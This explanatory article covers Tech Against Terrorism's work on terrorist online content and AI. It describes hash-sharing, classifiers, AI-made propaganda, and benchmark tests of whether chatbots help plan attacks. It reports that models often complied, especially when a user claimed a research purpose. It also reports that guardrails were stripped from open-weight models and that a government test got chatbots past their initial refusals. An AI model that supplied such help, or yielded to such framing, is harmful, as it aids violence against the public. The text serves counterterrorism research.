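# Adam Hadley on terrorist exploitation of generative AI

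## Adam Hadley, Tech Against Terrorism and the detection of terrorist content

Adam Hadley, who directs the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, has warned since 2023 that terrorists could use generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) to make propaganda that existing detection methods miss. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) he argues that the most serious near-term danger is the practical help AI models will give to someone planning an attack, above all once somebody has removed the safety training from a model that anyone can download. He wants developers to test for terrorist misuse before release and the firms that host and serve such models to have their own duties, but he does not ask for a general ban on publishing them.

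The first warning appeared in Hadley's year-end review, *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2023* (2023), soon after his organisation's first briefing on the subject. The second rests largely on the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a test of AI models that Tech Against Terrorism launched in July 2026 and had extended to more than 130 systems by October, as Kitson reported in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism spends most of its time on the older, plainer work of looking for propaganda, establishing who made it and writing to the platforms that carry it.

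### Career

In a July 2025 interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point (CTC), Hadley said he had studied physics and Middle Eastern studies, learned Arabic, and worked in start-ups and consultancies before he began studying terrorism. During a master's degree at King's College London, he applied natural language processing (computer analysis of ordinary text) to *Dabiq*, the magazine of Islamic State. He wanted to know which parts of the Qur'an and the Hadith (the reported sayings and acts of Muhammad) jihadist writers selected, and how they used abrogation, the doctrine that one passage of scripture can supersede another.

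An official working at the UN Security Council noticed the dissertation. The council's Counter-Terrorism Committee had just begun a very small, Swiss-funded research project on how terrorists used the internet, and Hadley joined it in 2016. By his account, the volume of terrorist content online was out of control at the time. He built the project into Tech Against Terrorism. Also in 2016, while freelancing as a data scientist, he founded QuantSpark, an analytics and AI consultancy. He still runs both organisations.

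Sources differ slightly on when Tech Against Terrorism was founded. CTC's editors and most of the organisation's own publications give 2016, but its homepage is titled *Disrupting Terrorism since 2015*. The defence-intelligence company Janes, introducing Hadley on a podcast in about 2021, dated the launch of the public-private partnership to 2017.

The British government made Hadley a Commander of the Order of the British Empire (CBE) in the 2024 King's Birthday Honours. The London Gazette's *Birthday Honours List* (2024), published on 15 June, gives the official citation as "For services to Tackling Terrorist Content Online." In a Tech Against Terrorism (2024) press release from the day before, Jonathan Hall KC, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, praised the group's "principled and expert agitation". Hadley is also a senior fellow at The Soufan Center, a security research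 organisation.

### Who pays, and what else Hadley sells

Tech Against Terrorism began as an initiative of the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, the UN office that supports the Security Council's committee. It calls itself a public-private partnership, though it is an independent non-profit, not a UN agency. When Janes interviewed Hadley, the Online Harms Foundation, which he had also founded, formally ran Tech Against Terrorism.

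Tech Against Terrorism says it protects its independence by drawing its funding equally from democratic governments and the technology industry. It names Spain, Switzerland, the Netherlands, South Korea, Canada and the United Kingdom among the governments. It also sells tailored services to companies and has received money from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry's joint counterterrorism body. In *What does GIFCT do, and what does Tech Against Terrorism do?* (2022), GIFCT explained that it was paying Tech Against Terrorism to mentor companies that hoped to become GIFCT members. GIFCT has since taken that work in-house.

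Canada's contribution is the easiest to trace. Public Safety Canada, the federal security ministry, committed about C$1.16 million for February 2020 to September 2021 under the agreement *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP)*, and C$1.95 million for April 2023 to March 2026 under *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP) Phase 2*. Australia has supported a team that responds to attacks around the clock. Microsoft's documented role is that of a partner, although it is often named alongside these supporters. Tech Against Terrorism describes a joint project to improve a Microsoft service that flags possible terrorist content. Microsoft also helped found GIFCT.

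Tech Against Terrorism has a very small staff. Hadley told Janes that he had six people and hoped for ten; four years later he told CTC that the team numbered five to ten. "I don't want a bigger team. I don't want more funding," he said, arguing that organisations become less effective as they grow and that a tight budget forces his people to think about results before they start. He also estimates that AI tools have made each analyst about ten times as productive.

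However, the headcount and the description of two equal halves do not include some technical capacity that Tech Against Terrorism gets from QuantSpark, its director's private business. Hadley told CTC that the organisation would not have survived on government grants and technology companies alone, and that QuantSpark's engineers had given it an "almost pro bono" pool of specialists.

Hadley's business, QuantSpark, sells AI services, so he has a commercial interest in some of what he recommends. *Adam Hadley CBE*, a profile published by the London defence think tank RUSI, describes QuantSpark as building analytical tools for government and private-sector clients. In the CTC interview, Hadley said that governments lagged far behind in adopting AI and that intelligence work was "ripe for disruption". A consultancy with public-sector customers could profit if governments acted on that advice.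 His non-profit also earns fees from the industry whose moderation he criticises, and it has offered to help AI developers build its list of terrorist uses into their testing.

This matters particularly because many of the figures he relies on come from his own organisation, but it does not mean he inflates the danger. In the same interview he said that terrorists' use of the internet had changed little and that AI had not yet brought a big shift, which he would have had little reason to volunteer if he were trying to sell AI.

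### One video through the TCAP

The organisation's main tool is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which has run since 2020. Analysts find propaganda, such as a video on a file-sharing site, often with just a keyword search, and then have to decide who produced it. The TCAP covers material from designated organisations, which are groups that a government or the UN has formally listed as terrorist. Hadley told CTC that it works from American designations. He has always defended this narrow scope. He told Janes that nobody is likely to settle what counts as hate speech, so his team concentrates on content that plainly belongs to terrorists.

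In practice the boundary is somewhat wider. In 2023 the TCAP began covering unofficial media outlets that support terrorist groups, along with instructional material connected to attack preparation. By the end of 2024 its list held 54 entities, including Hamas and Hizballah, which were added that year.

After the analyst verifies the video and submits its address, software saves a copy to an archive, computes the file's hashes (short digital fingerprints) and emails the platform with the video's exact location. The alert only notifies the platform, which decides for itself whether to remove the video. The system then keeps checking whether the address is live, according to the organisation's page on the *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform*. Hadley thinks small platforms benefit most, because they rarely employ anyone who can tell one armed group's output from another's.

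In *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024* (2024), Hadley reported running totals of more than 55,000 addresses identified and 34,000 alerts sent. The archive then held over 46,000 files. A later, undated page, *Understanding Hash List Sizes*, gives the figure as 53,990. Half a year after the 2024 review, Hadley told CTC that the group had reported "hundreds of thousands of pieces of content", which is hard to reconcile with these counts. He may have been counting several items at one address. The published totals are safer to use.

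In late 2025, Tech Against Terrorism tested how much terrorist content its analysts could find in a month. *Beyond 10,000 URLs* reports that they found 10,000 addresses in 30 days, mostly on social media and archiving sites, compared with an average of little more than 1,000 a month over the TCAP's first four years. The organisation concluded that "there is no maximum" to what it could detect, but one month shows only that the analysts had not run out of material by the time they reached 10,000. The result is better evidence that a handful of people using ordinary searches can find a great deal of terrorist material on well-known platforms. The same article asks governments to pay for more work of this kind, though not necessarily by Hadley's own team, which is in slight tension with his wish for no more money.

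When the organisation wrote up the exercise, 26.3% of the addresses that the analysts had submitted between 15 October and 15 November 2025 were still online, though some of those may have been only days old. The TCAP's first *Transparency Report* (2022) found that platforms removed 94% of the Islamist content they were alerted to but only 50% of the far-right content.

Alerts also depend on a host that is willing to act. Hadley told CTC that his team was tracking 400 websites that it judged were almost certainly owned or run by designated organisations. These sites have no moderators, so taking one down means persuading the companies that supply its hosting or domain name. Tech Against Terrorism disrupted eight such sites during 2024.

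### Fingerprints and classifiers

An alert deals with one copy of the video at one address, whereas the hash is meant to identify further copies. Tech Against Terrorism supplies two kinds of hash through its *Hash List API*, a feed that platforms can connect to their own systems.

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, is a string of digits computed from every bit of a file. Identical files always produce the same string, and files that differ at all produce unrelated strings. An exact hash is therefore very reliable for recognising identical copies of a file, but it cannot recognise altered ones. If a website automatically shrinks a picture to fit a phone screen, for example, the smaller version has a different exact hash.

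A perceptual hash is a fingerprint computed from a picture's appearance, so similar pictures get similar fingerprints. A simple program might lay a four-by-four grid over an image and write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives a 16-bit fingerprint. To compare two pictures, the program counts the positions where their fingerprints differ and reports a match if there are three or fewer.

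| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the original | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, already on the list | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 0 | yes |
| Resized copy | 1011 0010 1100 0111 | 1 | yes |
| Unrelated new picture | 0001 0100 0101 1001 | 8 | no |

Resizing has moved one square across the line between dark and bright, but the copy still matches. The unrelated picture differs in half its bits, as expected by chance. If each bit were a coin toss, about 1% of unrelated pictures would fall within three bits of the original (697 of the 65,536 possible fingerprints). Each innocent upload would then produce about 4,000 false matches on a list of 400,000 items. Working systems therefore use much longer fingerprints, which make accidental matches far rarer.

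Platforms share hashes because a hash list is more useful the more platforms contribute to it. GIFCT keeps the industry's common database. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up the forum in 2017, and it is now an independent non-profit. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it ended that year with 39 members and about 2.4 million hashes, which represent roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and only 200 texts. Seven companies joined in 2025, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and X (formerly Twitter) left.

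When one member finds a terrorist video that meets GIFCT's criteria, it computes the video's hash and adds the hash to the database. It does not share the video itself or the data of the user who posted it. If somebody uploads the same video to another member's service, that company's software hashes the upload, finds the match and flags it for a person to review. The company then applies its own rules, and a match does not trigger automatic removal.

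Joining GIFCT does not mean that a company uses the database, either. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services as connected or in the process of connecting, and the list does not include TikTok, Snap or Roblox, which all joined in 2025. Members also do little to check the entries. They had left feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, although nearly all of it agreed with the labels.

Tech Against Terrorism's own list is smaller, with 213,512 hashed items. The organisation says verification takes effort because terrorist groups publish irregularly and whether an item counts as terrorist content often depends on its context. Databases of child sexual abuse material, backed by decades of law and investment, often hold millions of hashes.

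Every method described so far checks whether a file is a copy of something a person has already judged. A classifier instead assesses what the content means. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it then estimates how likely a file is to be, for instance, recruitment material, even if nobody has seen that file before. A matching system can show only that the unrelated picture in the table is not on its list, while a classifier can take into account the symbols in the image and the words of the caption. In 2024 Hadley's team finished its own classifier, a large language model that sorts terrorist content for the TCAP.

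A classifier's result is less certain than a perceptual match. A match with a long fingerprint is strong evidence that two pictures are the same, whereas a classifier sorts content by its meaning, and a news report may contain the same flag and slogans as the propaganda it describes. Matching has this problem too, to some extent, because a journalist's clip of an execution video can match the original. This is one reason GIFCT's procedure sends a match to a human reviewer and Microsoft's classifier flags content for further review.

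## Does AI-made propaganda defeat content moderation?

Generative AI has not defeated content moderation so far. Supporters of terrorist groups make propaganda with it, and some of it has received millions of views. But platforms still rely on hash-sharing, the pooling of digital fingerprints of content, three years after Hadley warned that AI might ruin it. Researchers also keep finding old Islamic State videos on large platforms, and posting those did not require AI. Hadley's warning is hard to test because the industry's figures do not show how often its systems miss AI-made material.

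### The November 2023 briefing

Tech Against Terrorism published its first briefing on terrorist use of generative AI in early November 2023. According to the summary, *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, analysts had archived more than 5,000 AI-generated items shared in terrorist and violent extremist spaces online. The organisation described these as only a fraction of such material on the internet, and the count does not show what share of extremist material was made with AI.

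The individual cases were modest. A technical support group for Islamic State sympathisers had published advice on using a well-known chatbot without giving themselves away. One supporter claimed to have transcribed and translated a leader's message with an AI tool. An outlet that supports al-Qaeda had based posters on images that were very probably AI-generated, and a channel on a messaging app was sharing racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi pictures, allegedly made with an ordinary phone app. Two of the four cases in the summary involve no images, and none is an altered copy that got past a hash list. Hadley also told WIRED that AI-generated content had surged around the Israel-Hamas war since that October.

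Tech Against Terrorism called all this "tentative experimentation", though it expected more serious use to follow. It also listed six ways terrorist and violent extremist (TVE) actors could use the technology. It uses that term for terrorist groups, their supporters and violent extremists of any ideology. The definitions below follow its later explainer, *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*.

| Category | What TVE actors could do | What it would strain |
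|---|---|---|
| Media spawning | Turn one image or video into thousands of altered versions | Hash-matching and other automated detection |
| Automated multilingual translation | Put the same text into many languages | People who check text in each language |
| Fully synthetic propaganda | Make speeches, images or interactive environments from nothing | Moderation as a whole, through volume |
| Variant recycling | Rework old propaganda so that it looks new | Hash-matching |
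| Personalised propaganda | Adapt messages to recruit particular groups of people | No particular method; the aim is recruitment |
| Subverting moderation | Design versions specifically to get past existing checks | Whichever check the designer has in mind |

The categories overlap, since a reworked old video could also be one of a thousand altered versions. They are possibilities, and the four cases in the summary cover only a few of them.

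Hadley's language in the press was more dramatic. If terrorists began using AI to manipulate imagery at scale, he told WIRED, "this could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution". The Jerusalem Post reported him as adding that this would be a real concern in "six months or so". His warning is compatible with the briefing's cautious findings, because the briefing described what its analysts had seen by November 2023, while he was describing what might happen if terrorists adopted a practice they were not yet known to be using on any scale. The summary contains the same conditional warning, that AI variations "could render these tools obsolete".

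Some of the coverage omitted the condition. The Jerusalem Post presented the cases as content that had already "started to evade previous defenses", although a guide to using a chatbot discreetly does not evade a hash list. An independent assessment four months later was closer to the original. In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, Wells (2024) found relatively few signs that terrorists were exploiting generative AI, but shared the worry about hash-based removal.

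### Altered copies and sheer volume

Hash-sharing has never caught new propaganda, whether photographed or AI-generated. Hadley's warning would come true only if AI produced altered copies that perceptual hashing cannot match to the originals, or so much new material that classifiers and human reviewers cannot keep up.

Platforms dealt with altered copies well before generative AI was widely available. GIFCT labels some of the hashes in its database by attack. At the end of 2025, 90,772 were connected with the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019 and 119,764 with a killing in Udaipur, India, in June 2022. One file can have several hashes, so these are not counts of edited copies. But the attackers can have produced only a small amount of footage, so such large totals suggest that platforms kept adding hashes for a great many versions of it.

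AI makes such versions easier to produce and could make them differ more from the original. Computer scientists have shown that deliberate changes too small to see can stop a known image from matching, and *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a countermeasure tested on eight perceptual hashes. That work concerns what a capable attacker could do in principle and is not evidence that terrorists are doing it.

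An increase in volume can make moderation much worse even if the tools work as well as before. Suppose 1,000 new extremist items reach a platform each day and its classifier flags 90% of them. Reviewers have 900 items to check, and 100 get through. If AI multiplies the supply by ten and the classifier still flags 90%, reviewers have 9,000 items to check and 1,000 get through. A large company might be able to hire more reviewers or improve its classifier, but a small file-sharing site with one moderator probably could not.

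So a good deal depends on how much AI-made propaganda there actually is.

### What researchers have counted

Tech Against Terrorism's archive grew quickly. The organisation said in an undated statement that it held more than 20,000 AI-generated items. In June 2024 Hadley told WIRED that his team had archived tens of thousands of images from far-right extremists alone, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* of the article. Some of the growth may be because analysts searched harder. The organisation has not said what proportion of the propaganda it sees is AI-made.

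Researchers writing for GNET (2025), GIFCT's academic research arm, made a narrower count and got a smaller number. They collected posts from 38 white supremacist channels between January 2018 and April 2024, searched for words connected with AI, and manually reviewed posts containing only images, video or audio. They found 850 relevant posts, about 22 per channel, even though they had selected the channels because AI posts appeared there. The two figures need not conflict, since a few prolific channels could account for thousands of images, but the smaller one suggests that AI was a sideline for many of these communities in early 2024.

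Jihadist groups were experimenting too. Islamic State Khorasan Province, the Islamic State branch based in Afghanistan, used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024. But according to a separate GNET article, most of the AI material came from Islamic State's supporters, not its official accounts. In December 2025, *Making nightmares into reality*, an Associated Press report (Klepper, 2025), described militant groups as still unsure what to do with the technology.

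The most useful recent evidence comes from *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that monitors extremism. ISD researchers spent six months following jihadist material made partly or wholly with AI. They found 150 such videos on TikTok, posted by 71 accounts and viewed more than 5.4 million times in total. Many put famous attackers into popular video formats, such as dance routines or shots of a football crowd. Their makers included supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda, but also fans of mass killers and users who mainly wanted to provoke.

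Between June and August 2026, one account posted 25 cartoon versions of official Islamic State propaganda, which drew more than 137,000 views. Tech Against Terrorism had called this variant recycling. ISD reported that such versions appeared to get past moderation, but it could not establish why. They may have evaded perceptual matching, the platform may not have been checking for the originals, or a classifier may have misclassified them as harmless animation. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and only the first would support Hadley's prediction about hash-sharing.

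ISD's method also cannot produce a failure rate. Its researchers found videos through keyword searches and TikTok's recommendations, so they saw the videos that had stayed up but not those TikTok had blocked. On 2 September, 42 of the 71 accounts were still active. By 8 September, when ISD published its findings, all of them were gone, so moderation was slow but could still remove the accounts.

### Old videos, still online

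ISD's other 2026 study makes AI look like a secondary problem. Ayad (2026), in *Coordinating Through Chaos*, examined 500 accounts, channels and websites that supported Islamic State over a month from December 2025. Ayad mentions AI mainly as something supporters had tried, for example to turn written propaganda into audio. Most of the activity described is much simpler. Supporters posted clips of official videos, directed followers to other platforms and kept spare accounts in case they lost the first. These methods were "unchanged" but still worked.

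A TikTok account devoted to footage from Islamic State's early years, some of it ten years old, had drawn more than 283,000 views. On Facebook, a Bengali-language supporter received 359,000 views in one month from eight excerpts of official videos. That is about 45,000 views per clip, compared with an average of about 36,000 for the AI-made TikTok videos in ISD's later study. The comparison is rough because it is between one successful Facebook account and an average for TikTok videos, but it shows that propagandists can reach a large audience without AI.

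A hash list ought to recognise an official video from a decade ago. GIFCT lists Facebook among the services that are connected to its database or in the process of connecting. Some uploaders had made simple edits, which may have prevented a match, but Ayad also found clearly branded, unaltered videos. Either nobody had added those videos to a list that Facebook used, or Facebook was not checking for matches or was not acting on them. Language seems to be part of the explanation. On Facebook, Bengali-language accounts had the highest engagement on unaltered videos and appeared to face less moderation than others. A group of TikTok accounts seemed to have survived by posting in Kurdish.

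Ayad also found more engagement with terrorist content on individual influencers' accounts than ISD had recorded before, but could not tell whether weaker moderation, the platforms' mechanics or the supporters' tactics had caused it. A platform would probably reduce that engagement more by hiring Bengali-speaking moderators than by buying a detector of AI-generated images.

GIFCT's records do not show hash-sharing collapsing, either. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025, yet the number of distinct items was 408,000 both in that year's report and in GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025). GIFCT may have carried the older figure forward. If both figures are right, most of the additions may have been further versions of material already in the database, or removals may have cancelled out the new items. The database could also keep growing while catching a smaller and smaller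 share of what people post. Testing whether Hadley's fear is coming true would require knowing how many items are AI-made and how often an upload produces a match, and GIFCT's account of the database gives neither figure.

### Does the extra propaganda persuade anyone?

Some sceptics think the debate overrates propaganda. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a May 2026 article in the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, accepts that AI lets terrorists produce more material faster and more cheaply, but finds that the results so far have been limited in scale and had little impact. People rarely join a terrorist movement just because they have seen a well-made video, and everybody else can now produce more content too, so terrorists face much more competition for attention. A group may also lose standing with its supporters if its messages seem artificial. This risk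 should be greatest for jihadists, who place great value on recognised religious authority.

Broekaert and Clarke take a middle position in *Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*. They argue that AI only moderately worsens the threat from likely terrorist uses such as propaganda, although small gains for terrorists can add up.

The sceptics are persuasive about recruitment, but they do not answer Hadley's technical point, because moderators have to deal with large volumes of poor-quality propaganda whether or not it converts anyone. ISD's findings also weaken the argument about authenticity, at least for younger audiences. Nobody watching a dead preacher at a football match thinks the video is real, and the people who share it do not seem to mind. ISD found that much of this audience cared more about violence than about doctrine, so religious authority is less of a constraint than the sceptics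 suppose. View counts do not show whether any of those viewers went on to do anything.

### Hadley's assessment in 2025

Hadley's own emphasis shifted over the same period. In February 2024, WIRED reported on chatbots whose makers had instructed them to deny the Holocaust. Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* of the article quotes Hadley as saying that the "weaponization of these rudimentary chatbots" was already a reality. That June, he told WIRED that extremists were using generative AI to make content and run fake accounts, and that there was a significant risk of large-scale production.

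By July 2025 he sounded much calmer. He told the Guardian that terrorists were using AI to accelerate what they already did rather than transform it. He also said that month, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, that terrorists' content production had improved somewhat but that there had been no "big shift with AI". The trend that worried him most was propaganda tailored to the individual, one of the six categories from 2023, but he put it at "0.01 percent of activity". He did not explain how he arrived at that number, and he probably meant "hardly any".

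He also complained that the debate about generative AI was crowding out common sense. The 400 or so websites that his team attributed to designated organisations held terabytes of freely accessible material, he said, and very little was being done about them. Ayad's findings half a year later support Hadley's complaint that obvious material is neglected. They are also in tension with Hadley's 2023 warning, since a terrorist group that can leave its archive on an open website has little reason to disguise each video with AI. Hadley made a similar point when he said that terrorists follow the path of least resistance.

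He still saw a danger "down the line" from agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. He said somebody could use them to run 10,000 social media profiles that post automatically, and that terrorists might be able to create tens of thousands of accounts before long. In June 2024 he had said extremists were already using AI-run fake accounts, so the new element in 2025 was the scale.

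This is a better version of the 2023 argument because it does not depend on terrorists defeating a particular kind of fingerprint. Thousands of accounts each posting slightly different material would strain matching, classifiers and reviewers at the same time, and removing one account would achieve very little. But this is still a forecast. ISD's TikTok study found 71 accounts, which ISD described as the work of supporters, fans and trolls, not of an automated network.

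### The Microsoft pilot

Hadley's technical response came in the same week as the original warning. On the eve of a summit in Paris on 10 November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism and Microsoft announced a pilot project to improve the detection of terrorist content with AI. According to the announcement, Microsoft was also a founding funder of Tech Against Terrorism.

Tech Against Terrorism would give Microsoft access to the verified propaganda in the TCAP archive. The two would use it to test and improve Azure AI Content Safety, a Microsoft service that analyses text, images and video. A person would review whatever the service flagged. If the pilot succeeded, small platforms and non-profits, which are least able to build their own classifiers, might get the tool through the TCAP.

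The partners planned to assess how often the tool flagged innocent material, how much terrorist content it missed, whether its errors showed bias, and how it affected human rights. They promised a briefing on their initial findings within six months, by around May 2024. The announcement describes what Hadley wanted to build but contains no results on how well it worked.

He described the project in two ways. Tech Against Terrorism's *News Mention* quotes him telling WIRED about "a sort of gen AI detection system", while in the announcement he spoke of detecting harmful content, including AI-generated terrorist content. The second aim is more useful, because a tool that only recognises AI-generated images would flag many harmless pictures and miss every execution video shot with a camera. A classifier that recognises terrorist propaganda by its meaning could in principle catch both the original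 video and its cartoon version.

The TCAP archive consists largely of propaganda that analysts have tied to particular organisations, whereas many of the AI-made videos that ISD found in 2026 were jokes and tributes by people with no clear connection to any group. A classifier could do very well on the archive and still miss a joke video of a dancing gunman, so it would also need to be tested on videos like these.

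## Do AI models give terrorists usable help?

Many AI models will answer at least some of the questions a terrorist might ask. Tech Against Terrorism has found this twice, and independent testers have found it too. It is much harder to say whether the answers have made attacks more likely or more deadly.

In July 2025 Hadley had still not seen AI cause a big shift in terrorism. A year later his main worry about AI was what information models would give terrorists, and he complained that almost nobody measured this. By then Tech Against Terrorism had begun measuring it with its Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark and was also keeping a list of real cases.

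### Capability and disposition

Hadley distinguishes between a model's capability (its knowledge) and its disposition (which requests it will carry out). He expects capability to keep rising, because developers cannot easily build a model that can reason like a chemist but not about explosives. So he thinks safety depends on disposition, which developers control through guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.

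A British and American government evaluation that Hadley cites shows the difference between a model's capability and its disposition. The evaluators tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a 32-step cyberattack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. Its capability was therefore middling, but its disposition was poor because its guardrails did not stop it from attempting the attack.

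Counterterrorism officers care about uplift, Hadley's term for the help a model gives beyond what a person could find in ordinary public sources. Uplift depends on both whether the model has the relevant information and whether it complies with the request. A model that complies but lacks the information gives no uplift, and neither does one that confidently gives a wrong answer.

Disposition can get worse even as models improve. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether new models would try to persuade people to do things like join an extremist movement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, and the researchers judged that Google's models had got worse. This supports Hadley's view that disposition depends on the work developers put into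 it.

He also complains that official reviews concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, partly supports him. It says developers and government institutes take AI-enabled terrorism seriously, but the kinds it lists are cyber, biological and chemical. Most terrorists spend more time on money, secrecy and choosing targets than on these weapons and attacks.

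### The July 2026 pilot

Tech Against Terrorism launched the benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July 2026 with results for 27 models. Four were closed models, available only through a company's service. The other 23 were open-weight models, published as files that anyone can download, run and change, and that nobody can recall. Two of these were stripped models, whose guardrails someone had already removed.

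The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (its press release says 151) and tested 26 of them. The testers made each request once, in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. They varied only the stated purpose. Some versions declared an intention to cause harm, some gave no particular purpose, and some claimed a harmless one such as research. The testers then graded nearly 2,500 responses.

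Models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they gave what Hadley calls hedged compliance, opening with a refusal or warning and then supplying the harmful content. About a third of all responses gave uplift, or usable help. If full refusals provided no such help, roughly three-quarters of the other responses provided it.

Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content stayed the same. Guardrails evidently rely heavily on what users say about themselves, and a terrorist has good reason to lie. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because real researchers ask such questions and a model cannot check who is asking.

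Refusal rates also varied by subject. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those on knives, acquiring firearms and some other weapons. Hadley adds that the models complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about keeping an operation secret or using AI agents to plan one. He concludes that developers built guardrails for the questions they expected.

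Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, alongside the two models stripped of their guardrails, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism says that being open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. Falcon3's rank shows that an open-weight model can refuse well while its guardrails are in place, but four closed models are too few for a general comparison.

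The pilot's 2,500 responses covered 27 models, or about 93 responses each, which is a small sample for a ranking. If every model received the same requests under all three purposes, that is about 31 different requests, or little more than one for each type of misuse. A refusal rate based on 93 independent answers would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and these answers were not independent, because each request was repeated for three purposes. The results can therefore separate the best models from the worst, but they are too imprecise to rank models with similar scores.

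The figures for each type of misuse have a similar weakness. Each is based on fewer than 100 responses, nearly all of them to versions of the same one or two requests, so different wording might have changed the results substantially. The effect of the stated purpose is the most reliable finding, because it comes from comparing the same models on the same requests, with more than 800 responses for each purpose.

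Hadley describes every figure in the pilot as a lower bound. That is fair in that a real plotter can rephrase a question or keep asking. It is less convincing for the average across all models, because the pilot gave an obscure open-weight model as much weight as a widely used chatbot and included two stripped models chosen as a worst case. If all the compliant answers from those two models counted as uplift, excluding the pair would lower the overall rate from about 33% to about 28%.

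### Three in five models

The second round, in October 2026, covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

This standard is strict but defensible, because a plotter may need only one good answer. But it makes the failure rate depend partly on how many questions the testers ask. A model that refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests would have about a 63% chance of answering at least one out of 200, and so of failing. The October result also cannot show that models got worse after July, because the July figure was a share of responses and the October figure is a share of models.

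Every stripped model failed, so the headline failure rate depends heavily on how many stripped models the testers included. Neither Kitson nor The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) gives that number. The table below is hypothetical and assumes exactly 130 models and 78 failures, or three in five.

| Stripped models in the sample | Other models | Failures among the others | Failure rate of the others |
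|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 68 | 57% |
| 20 | 110 | 58 | 53% |
| 40 | 90 | 38 | 42% |
| 60 | 70 | 18 | 26% |

The headline rate describes ordinary models fairly well if ten of the models were stripped, but if 60 were, it mostly describes models that somebody had deliberately stripped. Even the lowest rate in the table would be worrying, but a developer or a government minister would draw different lessons from the first row than from the last.

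Comparing two versions of the same model avoids this difficulty. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after its guardrails were removed. Meta replied that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies forbid harmful use. The score of 97 supports the claim about evaluations, but the policies are a weak answer because a person who has removed a model's guardrails to plan an attack will not be deterred by its terms of use.

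Other models share Llama's weakness. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found that people could defeat the safeguards of every one.

### Tests by other organisations

Hadley's organisation wrote the questions, graded the answers and campaigns on the results, so it matters that others have found much the same. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a test of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that investigators used the chatbots to develop attack plots that the office called "viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror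 Attacks* (2026) reported that all four supplied information for hypothetical attacks despite initial refusals. This supports Hadley's claim that single questions understate the problem. It also shows that a determined user could get information from Claude despite its high rank in his pilot.

Chatbots differed widely in an earlier test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in all its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time. Imran Ahmed, who heads the center, called the risk "entirely preventable".

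Meta said at the time that it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Meta can change that chatbot because it runs it, but it can't change a copy of Llama that has been stripped of its safeguards and is on somebody else's computer. This is the practical difference between the two halves of Hadley's warning.

### Cases on record

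These tests show how models respond to testers. For evidence about real attackers, Hadley relies on his organisation's incident tracker. By July 2026 it held more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

The tracker lists a case only if it is publicly known and the person involved used AI as an "operational assistant", which appears to exclude people who used AI only for propaganda. But it covers mass violence as well as terrorism and extremism, and that could include a killer with no political cause, so the total is not a count of terrorist attacks.

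*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports one case cited by Tech Against Terrorism, the November 2025 explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi. The organisation found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. This links the deaths to AI but does not show that AI caused them. To establish that, one would have to know what ChatGPT answered, whether the cell used the answer, and whether it would have failed without it or could have quickly found the same information elsewhere.

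The number of cases will probably rise even if AI gives attackers no advantage, because more people now look things up with a chatbot. Hadley points out that the tracker also misses a lot, because prosecutions come months or years after the conduct they describe and many cases never reach court. The tracker probably undercounts how often attackers use AI, but its death toll could lead readers to overestimate how much difference that use has made.

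### Boko Haram

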